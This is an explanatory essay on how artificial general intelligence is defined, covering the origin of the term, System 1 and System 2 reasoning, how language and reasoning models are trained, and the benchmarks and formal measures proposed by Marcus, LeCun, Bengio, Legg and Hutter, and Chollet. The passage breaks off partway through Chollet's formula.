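# Definitions of artificial general intelligence: reasoning, planning and learning new tasks, and whether today's systems qualify

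## What AGI, System 1 and System 2 mean, and how today's models are built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can deal with many kinds of problem, whereas a chess program or a spam filter deals with one. Several companies say they aim to build it. Researchers have used the term since the late 1990s without agreeing on what "general" requires, so a system can meet one definition but not another. Some researchers would call a system AGI if it could take over most of the work that people do. Others require it to learn unfamiliar skills as readily as a person, or to reason and plan deliberately instead of answering by habit.

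Verdicts on whether a model is AGI can differ widely, as they do for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Its tests are a series of unfamiliar puzzles and games that people can solve without training. The newest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to learn by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. About 500 members of the public set the human baseline. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

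OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", as quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. The definition includes no test, but the Remote Labor Index comes fairly close to one. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes it as a set of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including design, architecture, data analysis and video animation. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Astra scores 20.8% in the results table of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

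Astra learns new games in fewer moves than most people but falls short on about four in five paid freelance projects. Neither result alone settles whether Astra is AGI, and people who accept both could still disagree. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. Freelance projects are only a small part of the economy. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally believes the company has reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra meets the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

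### Where the term came from

The division between work and learning is nearly as old as the term. The earliest known use is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud worried that self-replicating factories would let rival states multiply their arsenals in as little as a day, and that advanced AI could run such a build-up without human involvement. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could take the place of a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They need not resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people at tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell,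 Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes his definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound more abstract than it was.

AI researchers got the name from Shane Legg, who proposed it without knowing of Gubrud's paper. In the early 2000s Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on designs for broadly capable AI, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that this title was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, say 2001. For a while the book's title combined both names. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, lists it as the forthcoming "Real AI: New Approaches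 to Artificial General Intelligence".

Goertzel was not entirely happy with the term "artificial general intelligence", but the rival term "strong AI" had two drawbacks. It implied that existing programs were "weak", which seemed the wrong word for a chess computer like Deep Blue, and philosophers already used it for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. He also concedes that "general" is too strong a word, since every real system will be better at some problems than at others.

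The definition that stuck among researchers comes from the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*. In it, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) describe AGI, "loosely speaking", as systems that have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, can solve varied problems in varied contexts, and can learn to deal with problems "that they didn't know about at the time of their creation". They contrasted these with "narrow AI", programs for a particular job such as playing chess, diagnosing disease or driving a car. They also preferred "general" to "human-level", arguing that human abilities are too uneven to give a clear level, especially for machines built very differently from humans.

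In the opening chapter of *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel say that an intelligent system has to learn from its surroundings and build on earlier skills to reach harder goals. The General Problem Solver, an early program, broke a goal into subgoals until each was simple enough to handle directly. It succeeded with logic puzzles, but they do not count its problems as truly general, because the program learned nothing along the way. A machine that left the factory able to run any mine and fly any aircraft, but could never learn anything further, could replace people in most of the ways that concerned Gubrud, although he too mentions acquiring knowledge. On Goertzel and Pennachin's account, it would be a very large collection of narrow AI.

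### System 1 and System 2

Other definitions require deliberate thought and use terms from psychology to describe it. In *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000), Keith Stanovich and Richard West noted that several theories divided thinking into two kinds but gave them different names, and proposed the neutral labels System 1 and System 2. Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularized the labels.

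System 1 is fast, automatic thinking that draws on learned associations. People use it to complete the phrase "bread and …" or recognise anger in a face, without effort or a sense of choosing to. System 2 is slow, deliberate, step-by-step thinking that relies on working memory, the small store in which a person holds information while using it. Multiplying 17 by 24 in the head takes System 2. Most people work out that 17 × 20 is 340, hold that number in working memory while they find that 17 × 4 is 68, and add the two to get 408.

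The best-known illustration of the two systems in conflict is a puzzle that the psychologist Shane Frederick made famous in 2005. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The answer that springs to mind is ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. To solve it properly, let *b* be the price of the ball. The bat costs *b* + 1.00, so the two together cost 2*b* + 1.00. Setting this equal to 1.10 gives 2*b* = 0.10, so *b* = 0.05 and the ball costs five cents.

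According to Kahneman, System 1 produces the answer "ten cents" because the total splits so easily into a dollar and a dime, and System 2, which is supposed to check such answers, fails to correct it. People who get it wrong can easily do the arithmetic. Kahneman reports that more than half of the students who tried the puzzle at Harvard, MIT and Princeton gave the intuitive answer. Psychologists dispute whether the mind contains two such systems, and Kahneman himself treated them as convenient fictions, but discussions of AI have adopted the contrast between quick association and step-by-step reasoning.

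Someone who has seen the puzzle before can answer "five cents" instantly from memory. This matters for machines because the correct answer alone does not show which kind of thinking produced it.

### From predicting text to reasoning

A large language model, the kind of system at the core of ChatGPT or Claude, first learns to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, a long calculation that uses billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for every token that might come next.

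Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed. The penalty for each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true next token. After "The capital of France is", an untrained model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.02, for a penalty of about 3.9. At a probability of 0.6, the penalty would be about 0.5. The training procedure calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the penalty, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and goes on to the next passage. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens from books, websites and computer code. The model picks up facts and rules of grammar, without anyone entering them by hand, because they make the next token easier to predict.

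This stage is called pre-training. To produce text, the finished model picks a token according to the probabilities it assigns, adds it to the end of the input and runs again. Further training on sample conversations and human ratings turns a model that only continues documents into one that answers questions. After training, the weights usually stay the same no matter how much people use the model.

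If such a model must answer "17 × 24 =" immediately, it has one pass through its network to produce 408. It will answer correctly if the product was common enough in the training text or if the network has formed a circuit for multiplying numbers of that size. Otherwise it gives a number that looks plausible.

A model using a chain of thought writes intermediate steps before its answer. To multiply 17 by 24, it might write 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the 340 is still there when it adds. This replaces one hard prediction with a series of easier ones, and the extra steps give the model more computation to work with. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues at Google (2022), showed that large models wrote out their own steps when the prompt included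 a few worked solutions, and that they then solved many more arithmetic word problems.

These early chains imitated the way people write up solutions, which is rarely the way they find them. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, let developers go beyond imitation. They collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result or coding tasks with automatic tests. The model tries each problem many times, writing a different chain on each attempt, and the program marks the final answers. If a right answer scores one point, a wrong one scores none, and two attempts out of eight succeed, the average score is 0.25. The successful attempts are 0.75 above the average, so training makes their tokens more probable. The failures are 0.25 below it, so training makes their tokens less probable, but by a smaller amount. Over many rounds, habits of writing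 that lead to correct answers become more common. These have included writing longer chains, checking earlier steps, and dropping approaches that aren't working.

The result is a reasoning model, which works through a chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it trained its own, R1. Astra is the same kind of model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists pre-training and reinforcement learning as part of its development. Users usually do not see the full chain of thought. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to reason in private messages before they reply.

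A single next-token prediction resembles System 1 because it is quick, takes the same amount of computation whether the question is easy or hard, and depends on associations stored in the weights during training. A long chain of thought resembles System 2 because it takes time, proceeds in steps and can let the model catch an error before it answers, with the text written so far serving as working memory. But each step in the chain is itself a next-token prediction made by the same mechanism, so a reasoning model resembles System 2 only in how its steps build on one another.

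### Agents and harnesses

A model by itself only turns text, and often images, into more text. To act in the world, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it inputs, memory and tools. The harness sends the model a description of the situation, and the model replies with an action in an agreed format, such as a web search, a command to run or a move in a game. The harness carries out the action and sends back the result, and the model then chooses its next action. A model working towards a goal in this loop is an agent. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, for instance, Astra kept notes from move to move in its own shorthand, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its unfinished plans.

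A model's score can depend heavily on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so at each move the model had to work out the game again from a record of past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it. With the same weights, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

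Astra shows a similar gap. ARC Prize recorded a best score of 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. With the second harness, Astra completed 96% of levels in fewer actions than human players. ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same plain interface, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings that its products use. Both positions are reasonable, since the standard harness tests how much a model can do with minimal help, while product settings show what a customer would get.

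A definition of AGI therefore has to specify what it applies to. Burnell and colleagues favour judging the whole system, including built-in tools, partly because developers often do not disclose the parts and the parts may be hard to separate. They admit that this has the awkward consequence of making a model's intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

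### Ability, process and learning

Even when definitions judge the same system, they can differ in whether they measure its ability, its process or its learning. Ability is what the system can do. It can be measured by checking whether the system answers "five cents" to the bat-and-ball problem, or by counting its right answers across many problems. Burnell and colleagues deliberately consider only ability, not how the system gets its results. They propose testing a system on ten faculties, from perception to social cognition, and comparing its results with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Gubrud, who was interested in machines that could stand in for people, was also mostly concerned with ability.

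Process is how the system arrives at what it does. The bat-and-ball puzzle is widely available online, so a language model could reply "five cents" from memory, as a person who knows the trick does. A tester can tell recall from calculation by deleting the words "more than the ball", so that the bat simply costs $1.00 and the ball costs ten cents. A system that has memorised the famous answer will get the altered version wrong, while one that works through the prices will get both right. A definition that requires System 2 reasoning is about process, so a high score on familiar questions cannot show that a system meets it.

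Learning concerns how a system acquired an ability and how much experience it needed. Two models might solve the puzzle equally well by the same algebra, one after practising on a million similar problems and the other after reading a page of explanation. Goertzel and Pennachin's phrase about problems unknown at a system's creation points to this difference, and ARC-AGI-3 measures part of it. It counts the actions Astra took as well as recording whether Astra finished a game, so it shows how much experience of the game Astra needed. The count starts with the opening move, so it excludes the text and practice problems used to train Astra, as well as anything a human player learned before the game.

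## The view that AGI requires deliberate reasoning and planning

Some researchers would not call a system AGI if it answered every familiar question correctly but did so only by association. *System-2 Reasoning via Generality and Adaptation* (2024) describes the components of System 2, or deliberate, reasoning as "crucial for achieving Artificial General Intelligence". Most of the argument for this requirement comes from Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, who often write of "human-level" AI instead of AGI. Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, while Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has criticised such networks since the 1990s. All three thought that neural networks lacked much the same abilities, but they had different ideas about how to add them.

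### Bengio on unfamiliar combinations

Bengio's slides for a 2019 lecture at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, labelled System 1 "Current DL" and System 2 "Future DL", where DL stands for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Bengio doubted that larger networks and more data would be enough to reach System 2, but he saw no need to abandon neural networks.

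Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, illustrate the difference between habit and deliberate reasoning with a drive home from work. On the usual route, a driver can chat with a passenger. At an unexpected roadblock, the driver asks for quiet because no habit fits the situation. Machine learning researchers had mostly tested habitual behavior. They would shuffle their examples and hold some back as a test, so the test resembled the training data and a system could score perfectly with good habits alone.

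Bengio wanted to test systematic generalisation, the ability to understand a new combination of familiar parts. One of his examples is a person trapped in a car who smashes the window with a headrest. Someone who knows about headrests and glass could think of this without ever having seen it done. A large enough training set would also include rare cases like this one, because a combination with probability *p* appears *Np* times on average in *N* examples. But Goyal and Bengio point out that people can also make sense of combinations for which *p* is zero, such as the plot of a science fiction story that could never happen in their lives. More data from the same source will not help with these, because *Np* is zero however large *N* becomes.

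Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues tested this on small networks in *Systematic Generalization* (2018). They showed the networks pictures of scattered letters and digits and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether there was an A to the left of a B. In the hardest version, the training questions paired each letter with only one other, and the test used the remaining pairs. Most networks did much worse than they had after training on many pairs, even though the training questions had included every letter and every relation. One network, built from modules arranged to match the structure of the question, did almost perfectly.

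That result fits Goyal and Bengio's proposed remedy of giving networks better inductive biases. An inductive bias is an assumption that leads a learner to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Goyal and Bengio want learners to prefer small, reusable pieces of knowledge about causes. A formula that adds 5% to last year's GDP may fit a country's records but fail when the economy changes, whereas *E* = *mc*² still holds.

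On this argument, they would accept a test that puts the learner in conditions that differ from its training and counts how many examples it needs before it copes, ideally none. They don't say what score would count as a pass. When a model has been trained on much of the internet, an outside tester can invent a new game or alter an old puzzle, but can't be sure that nothing like it was in the training data. This problem hardly arose with small networks. Bahdanau's team, for example, wrote the training questions and so knew exactly which pairs they had left out.

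### LeCun's architecture

A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving system may need thousands of trials to learn that taking a bend too fast is dangerous. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) attributes this difference to world models, internal representations that predict how a situation will change, including in response to one's own actions. The teenager already knows roughly what happens when a heavy object turns too fast, so doesn't have to crash to learn this. The paper proposes a design for a machine that could work the same way.

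The machine has six modules. Perception turns signals from cameras and other sensors into an estimate of the current state of the world, *s*₀. The actor proposes actions, and the world model predicts their results. The cost module gives each state a number for how bad it is. Part of that number is fixed in advance, like pain or hunger, and part is a learned prediction of how bad future states will be. A short-term memory stores states and costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

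In what LeCun calls Mode 1, by analogy with System 1, the machine simply reacts. A network called the policy takes in the state and gives an action in one pass, *a*₀ = *A*(*s*₀), without consulting the world model. Mode 2 is the counterpart of System 2. The actor proposes a whole sequence of actions, *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on. The world model predicts the state after the first action, *s*₁ = Pred(*s*₀, *a*₀), feeds that prediction back in to get *s*₂, and continues to the end of the sequence. The cost module then adds up the cost of the predicted states:

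*F* = *C*(*s*₁) + *C*(*s*₂) + … + *C*(*s*ₜ)

The actor looks for a sequence with a lower total and repeats the process until it finds a good one. Suppose a car is nearing a bend on a snowy road and the machine looks three steps ahead. If it keeps its speed, the first two steps add nothing to the total, but the world model predicts a skid at the third, which adds 100. Braking adds 2 at each step for lost time, or 6 in all, so the machine brakes. It carries out only the first action or first few actions, then looks at the road again and replans. Engineers have long controlled machinery this way, under the name model-predictive control, but they usually write the predictive model by hand, whereas LeCun wants the machine to learn it, mostly by watching.

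For actions that vary smoothly, such as the angle of a steering wheel, the machine can calculate how a tiny change in each action would alter *F* and adjust them all at once. The same calculation trains a neural network, but there it adjusts the weights instead of the actions. Longer tasks need plans at several levels. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a cook making crêpes. An observer can easily predict that the cook will fetch flour, milk and eggs and mix them, but can predict the exact path of the cook's hands only a moment ahead. So the machine should first plan in broad steps and then work out each one in detail. LeCun leaves open how the machine would learn to divide up a task, and calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the design.

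He gave two reasons why making language models larger would not be enough. Predicting tokens works for text but not for video, which has too many possible next frames to list and assign each a probability. The models also had no way to search for the best course of action. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) wrote of the machine learning of the time, "They cannot reason or plan." They noted that most systems used a fixed number of computational steps to get from input to output, whatever the problem.

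LeCun's objection about fixed steps has held up poorly, since a reasoning model can write a longer chain of thought for a harder problem. He also thought it "essentially impossible" to give language models a goal on the spot, but people now do this with agents every day. His worry about search is harder to dismiss, because a chain of thought can read like a plan without the model having predicted what each action will do. Subbarao Kambhampati, a specialist in automated planning, has raised a similar doubt, arguing that language models cannot plan by themselves.

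LeCun, who in 2026 proposed replacing the idea of AGI altogether, never set a formal test for it. He compares machines with a person who learns to drive in 20 hours of practice, and with the common sense of a house cat. Dawid and LeCun add household robots and cars that can drive anywhere without human attention. They knew that driverless taxis already ran in parts of San Francisco, Phoenix and Beijing, but self-driving cars still depended on things like complete maps and good weather. These measures concern physical skills and how much practice a system needs to learn one, so excelling at written exams would count for very little.

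### Marcus on symbols and world models

Marcus attributes the trouble with neural networks to how they handle rules. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he describes training a simple network to copy binary numbers. All the training examples were even numbers, which end in 0, such as 0010 and 1010. Given 1111, the network returned 1110, because the last digit of the output had always been 0 in training. A person who works out the rule "the output is *x*, whatever *x* is" answers 1111. The *x* is a symbol that can stand for anything, so the rule also applies to values that never appeared in training. Marcus argues that an intelligent system needs to work with symbols of this kind.

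Marcus argues that AGI also needs an explicit model of its situation, which is a record of the things in it and how they relate, updated as events unfold. Chess is one of his test cases. A conventional chess program stores the square of every piece and checks each move against the rules, so it never moves a bishop through a pawn. The rules appear many times in a language model's training data, yet Marcus pointed out that GPT-5, released in August 2025, still struggled to follow them. He took such errors to show that more data and computing power would not fix the problem. In Fortune (2025), he noted that xAI's Grok 3 remained unreliable after using 15 times the computing power of Grok 2. By December 2025 he was calling language models a "dress rehearsal" for AGI (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025).

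The blog Astral Codex Ten counters that people don't have clean world models either, only "complicated messy thought patterns" that come close to one when things go well. To support this, its author asked a five-year-old Marcus's trick questions for an early language model. If he is right, silly mistakes show that a system's model of the world has gaps, as people's models do, and a better network might have fewer gaps without any change of design.

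The other two disagree more about the solution than about the problem. Goyal and Bengio think that attention, the mechanism a language model uses to pick out the relevant parts of its input, already lets a network treat objects somewhat like variables in a program. LeCun associates Marcus with the view that networks need "hard-wired circuitry" for symbols. LeCun would rather treat reasoning as a search for actions that minimize a cost function, although he is not certain that this covers every kind of human reasoning.

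The release of GPT-6 Astra intensified the dispute. ARC Prize described the notes the model kept while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games as a symbolic world model. Marcus had campaigned for such models for nearly a decade, and his *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on the day of the release, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating". He was probably right that they are useful. But OpenAI has not explained how Astra came to write the notes, as Marcus complains, so outsiders can't tell whether its engineers built in special machinery or ordinary training was enough. If training was enough, Marcus was right that a capable system needs a symbolic world model, but his opponents were right that it can learn to build one without special machinery.

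Marcus called Astra's success at the games impressive but not "proof of AGI", and said the key question was how robust its world models would be outside the games. He expected it to do best where answers are easy to check and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports.

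### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

Marcus does have a test to offer. On 30 December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, which in shortened form are:

1. Watch a new film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and answer questions about the characters and their motives.
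2. Read a new novel and answer similar questions, including about things the text only implies.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of the quality of those in the *New York Times*, without making anything up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by working with a non-expert.
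7. Write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays that could win an Oscar, on the same condition.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same condition.
10. Translate mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do at least eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Ten separate systems would not count, but the bet allows some tailoring to each task, using perhaps $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel of judges makes the final decision. The pair left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because they did not want the bet to depend on advances in hardware.

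The tasks on the list require much more than deliberate thought, and the threshold for passing is high. Marcus and Brundage say that an ordinary adult could manage four of the tasks, two need an expert, and four test the limits of the most proficient people. A system that did everything expected of ordinary adults and experts would score six and fail. A reader commenting on the bet objected that the prize-winning books, screenplays and discoveries verge on superintelligence, and Forrester makes the same complaint. The objection is fair if failing the test is supposed to show that a system is not AGI. But Marcus and Brundage agreed only that passing would be strong evidence of generality, so a system could be general and still be unable to write a great novel.

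Marcus wrote in his piece on Astra that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He is a party to the bet, and his remark predates the models released later that autumn, including Claude Fable 5.2. Some of the tasks look close. Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than most people, though these are small puzzles and the bet requires "almost any" video game. The coding task requires code that is reliably free of bugs. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed about half the time on software jobs that would take a person years, provided the result was easy to check and needed few new ideas. For success nine times in ten, it predicted a limit closer to hours or days. A later clarification of the mathematics task requires the system to translate 20 papers out of 20, from different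 fields, so a single computer-checked proof would not be enough, however long.

### Do people have two systems?

Bengio and LeCun both borrow Kahneman's vocabulary of System 1 and System 2, a division psychologists have attacked for years. In *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (2009), Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued that its supporters defined the systems too loosely to test and had little evidence that two separate ones existed. In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), David Melnikoff and John Bargh found no good evidence that the features used to distinguish the two kinds of process occur together. One kind is supposed to be conscious, intentional, controllable and effortful, and the other none of these, which allows only two of the 16 possible combinations. A skilled typist, however, hits each key intentionally and with almost no effort.

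In *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles* (2011), Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules, often the same ones. Gigerenzer's favourite example is catching a ball. A fielder watches the ball and runs so that the angle of gaze stays constant, usually without being aware of the rule. Sailors and pilots learn and deliberately apply a version of this rule, which is that they will collide with another craft if it stays at the same angle.

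People need slow thought to solve the bat-and-ball problem less often than Kahneman thought. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) asked people for an immediate answer, under time pressure and while they were holding something else in memory, and then let them think again. Many of those who ended up with five cents had said five cents the first time, so they had not needed slow thought to correct a hasty answer.

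In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich answered the earlier critics by conceding some of their points. They replaced the word "systems" with two types of processing, and accepted that differences in speed, consciousness and other features are typical of the types but don't define them. They define Type 2 processing as needing working memory and allowing a person to reason from a supposition while keeping it separate from their beliefs. Type 1 runs automatically once triggered. If they are right, having people remember a pattern of dots while they reason should impair Type 2 thinking but not Type 1, and Evans and Stanovich cite experiments with this result. Their definition avoids the objection about mismatched features because it no longer requires the features to occur together. Whether the two types differ in kind or only in degree is still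 disputed. De Neys argued in 2021 that no existing evidence can settle the question, and that psychologists would lose nothing by dropping it.

Bengio's and LeCun's accounts are compatible with a difference of degree between System 1 and System 2. Goyal and Bengio say that someone learning a language applies its grammar rules slowly and consciously at first and then, with practice, by habit. They add that even imagination and planning rely on System 1 to suggest possibilities. LeCun's machine can use the plans it makes in Mode 2 to train the policy it uses in Mode 1, until it no longer needs to plan that task. Under a definition that required slow thought, a system would therefore score lower once it had learned a task well enough to stop planning it. If the difference is one of degree, whether a system has System 2 may have no yes-or-no answer, but a tester can still measure how well it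 copes with unfamiliar combinations and how many steps ahead its predictions hold up. Someone would then have to choose a pass mark, and of Bengio, LeCun and Marcus, only Marcus has agreed to one.

A trained chain of thought comes close to being Type 2 processing in Evans and Stanovich's sense. The text serves as working memory, and a model can write "suppose the ball costs ten cents", follow the supposition to a contradiction and drop it. OpenAI's work on harnesses includes a rough equivalent of the dot experiment, in which GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse at the ARC-AGI-3 games when it lost its reasoning after each move. But the definition also requires the answer to depend on the written steps. One could test this by changing the 340 to 350 in the model's working for 17 × 24 and seeing whether the answer changes from 408 to 418.

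Writing out steps can count as Type 2 processing even if training instilled the habit, just as long multiplication takes working memory even though schools drill children in it. But a child who does long multiplication perfectly can still be lost when a problem needs a method nobody has taught them. Type 2 processing is therefore a weaker requirement than the one Bengio had in mind, and a model could meet it without being able to deal with anything new.

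## The view that AGI is the efficient learning of new tasks

This view defines AGI by its ability to cope with the unfamiliar, whether or not it deliberates. A system is general if it can learn skills that neither it nor its designers prepared for, and it becomes AGI once it learns them as readily as a person does. Goertzel and Pennachin had a similar idea but gave no way to measure it. Two later attempts to make the idea exact, in 2007 and 2019, produced formulas that nobody can calculate, though the 2019 attempt also produced the ARC-AGI tests.

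### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, wrote the 2007 formula with Marcus Hutter. Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reduces psychologists' and AI researchers' informal definitions of intelligence to the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any game, puzzle or other situation that returns an observation and a reward after each of the agent's actions, where the reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In one of the paper's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

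The formula adds up how well the agent does in every such environment:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent, *μ* is an environment, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

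Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 5. Their weights would be 2^(−2) = 0.25 and 2^(−5) = 0.03125. An agent that scores 1 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one gets 0.25. An agent that scores 0.5 in the simple environment and 1 in the complex one gets 0.125 + 0.03125, or about 0.156. The second agent has the higher unweighted average but the lower total, because it does worse in the simple environment, which has more weight.

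Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the evidence is the best one to bet on. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of *k*, but its next value is 58. An agent that bets on simple patterns will do well in simple environments, so giving those environments more weight rewards that agent. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The choice of weights matters because, with equal weights, the second agent in the example would win by 0.75 to 0.5.

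Under this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue scores lower than a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. Deep Blue can only play chess, which is complex enough to have a tiny weight, while the basic program gains a little on almost every task.

Nobody can calculate Υ for a real system. The sum has infinitely many terms, and even a single term requires *K*, the length of the shortest program. To be sure that a program is the shortest, one would have to run all the shorter ones and check that none gives the same result. Some of these never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", which means that a calculation can approach the answer without anyone knowing how near it is. *K* also depends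 on the programming language. Changing the language alters every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but this can reverse a ranking. If the two complexities in the example became 4 and 3, the second agent would outscore the first by 0.156 to 0.0625.

Legg and Hutter accept this because they wanted a definition, and they suggest that testers could approximate it by trying an agent in a large random sample of environments. This would give each agent a score, but the definition doesn't specify what score counts as AGI. Legg and Hutter don't know how a person would score, and suspect that people might not do much better than some learning programs, because the human brain is specialised for human senses.

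Their measure does reward fast learning, since an agent that explores for a long time earns less in the meantime. But anything the agent already knows when it enters an environment also counts in its favour, however it learned it.

### Buying skill

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, wanted to measure intelligence without crediting a system for prior knowledge it had been given. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that developers can raise a system's skill at a known task as much as they like, either by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or by supplying more training data. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years. It could play only a version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions had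 found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet thinks that people overrate such systems because they judge them as they would a person. Someone who plays chess well had to learn it, and could probably have learned many other things instead. We can't infer the same from a machine's skill. With unlimited data, a program could master any video game by storing the right move for a huge number of situations and looking up the closest match, but it would fail as soon as the rules changed.

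Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gains for the prior knowledge and experience it uses. He also rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all intelligence on one absolute scale. Human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but they do worse than a simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. Since no mind is good at everything, Chollet would measure a system only over a stated range of tasks, and for AGI he chooses the tasks that people can learn.

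### Chollet's formula

Leaving out some subscripts, the formula is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ *ω* × *θ* × Σ Pr(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

Most of the terms refer to the "solution", the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Suppose the solution to some task is 1,000 bits long.

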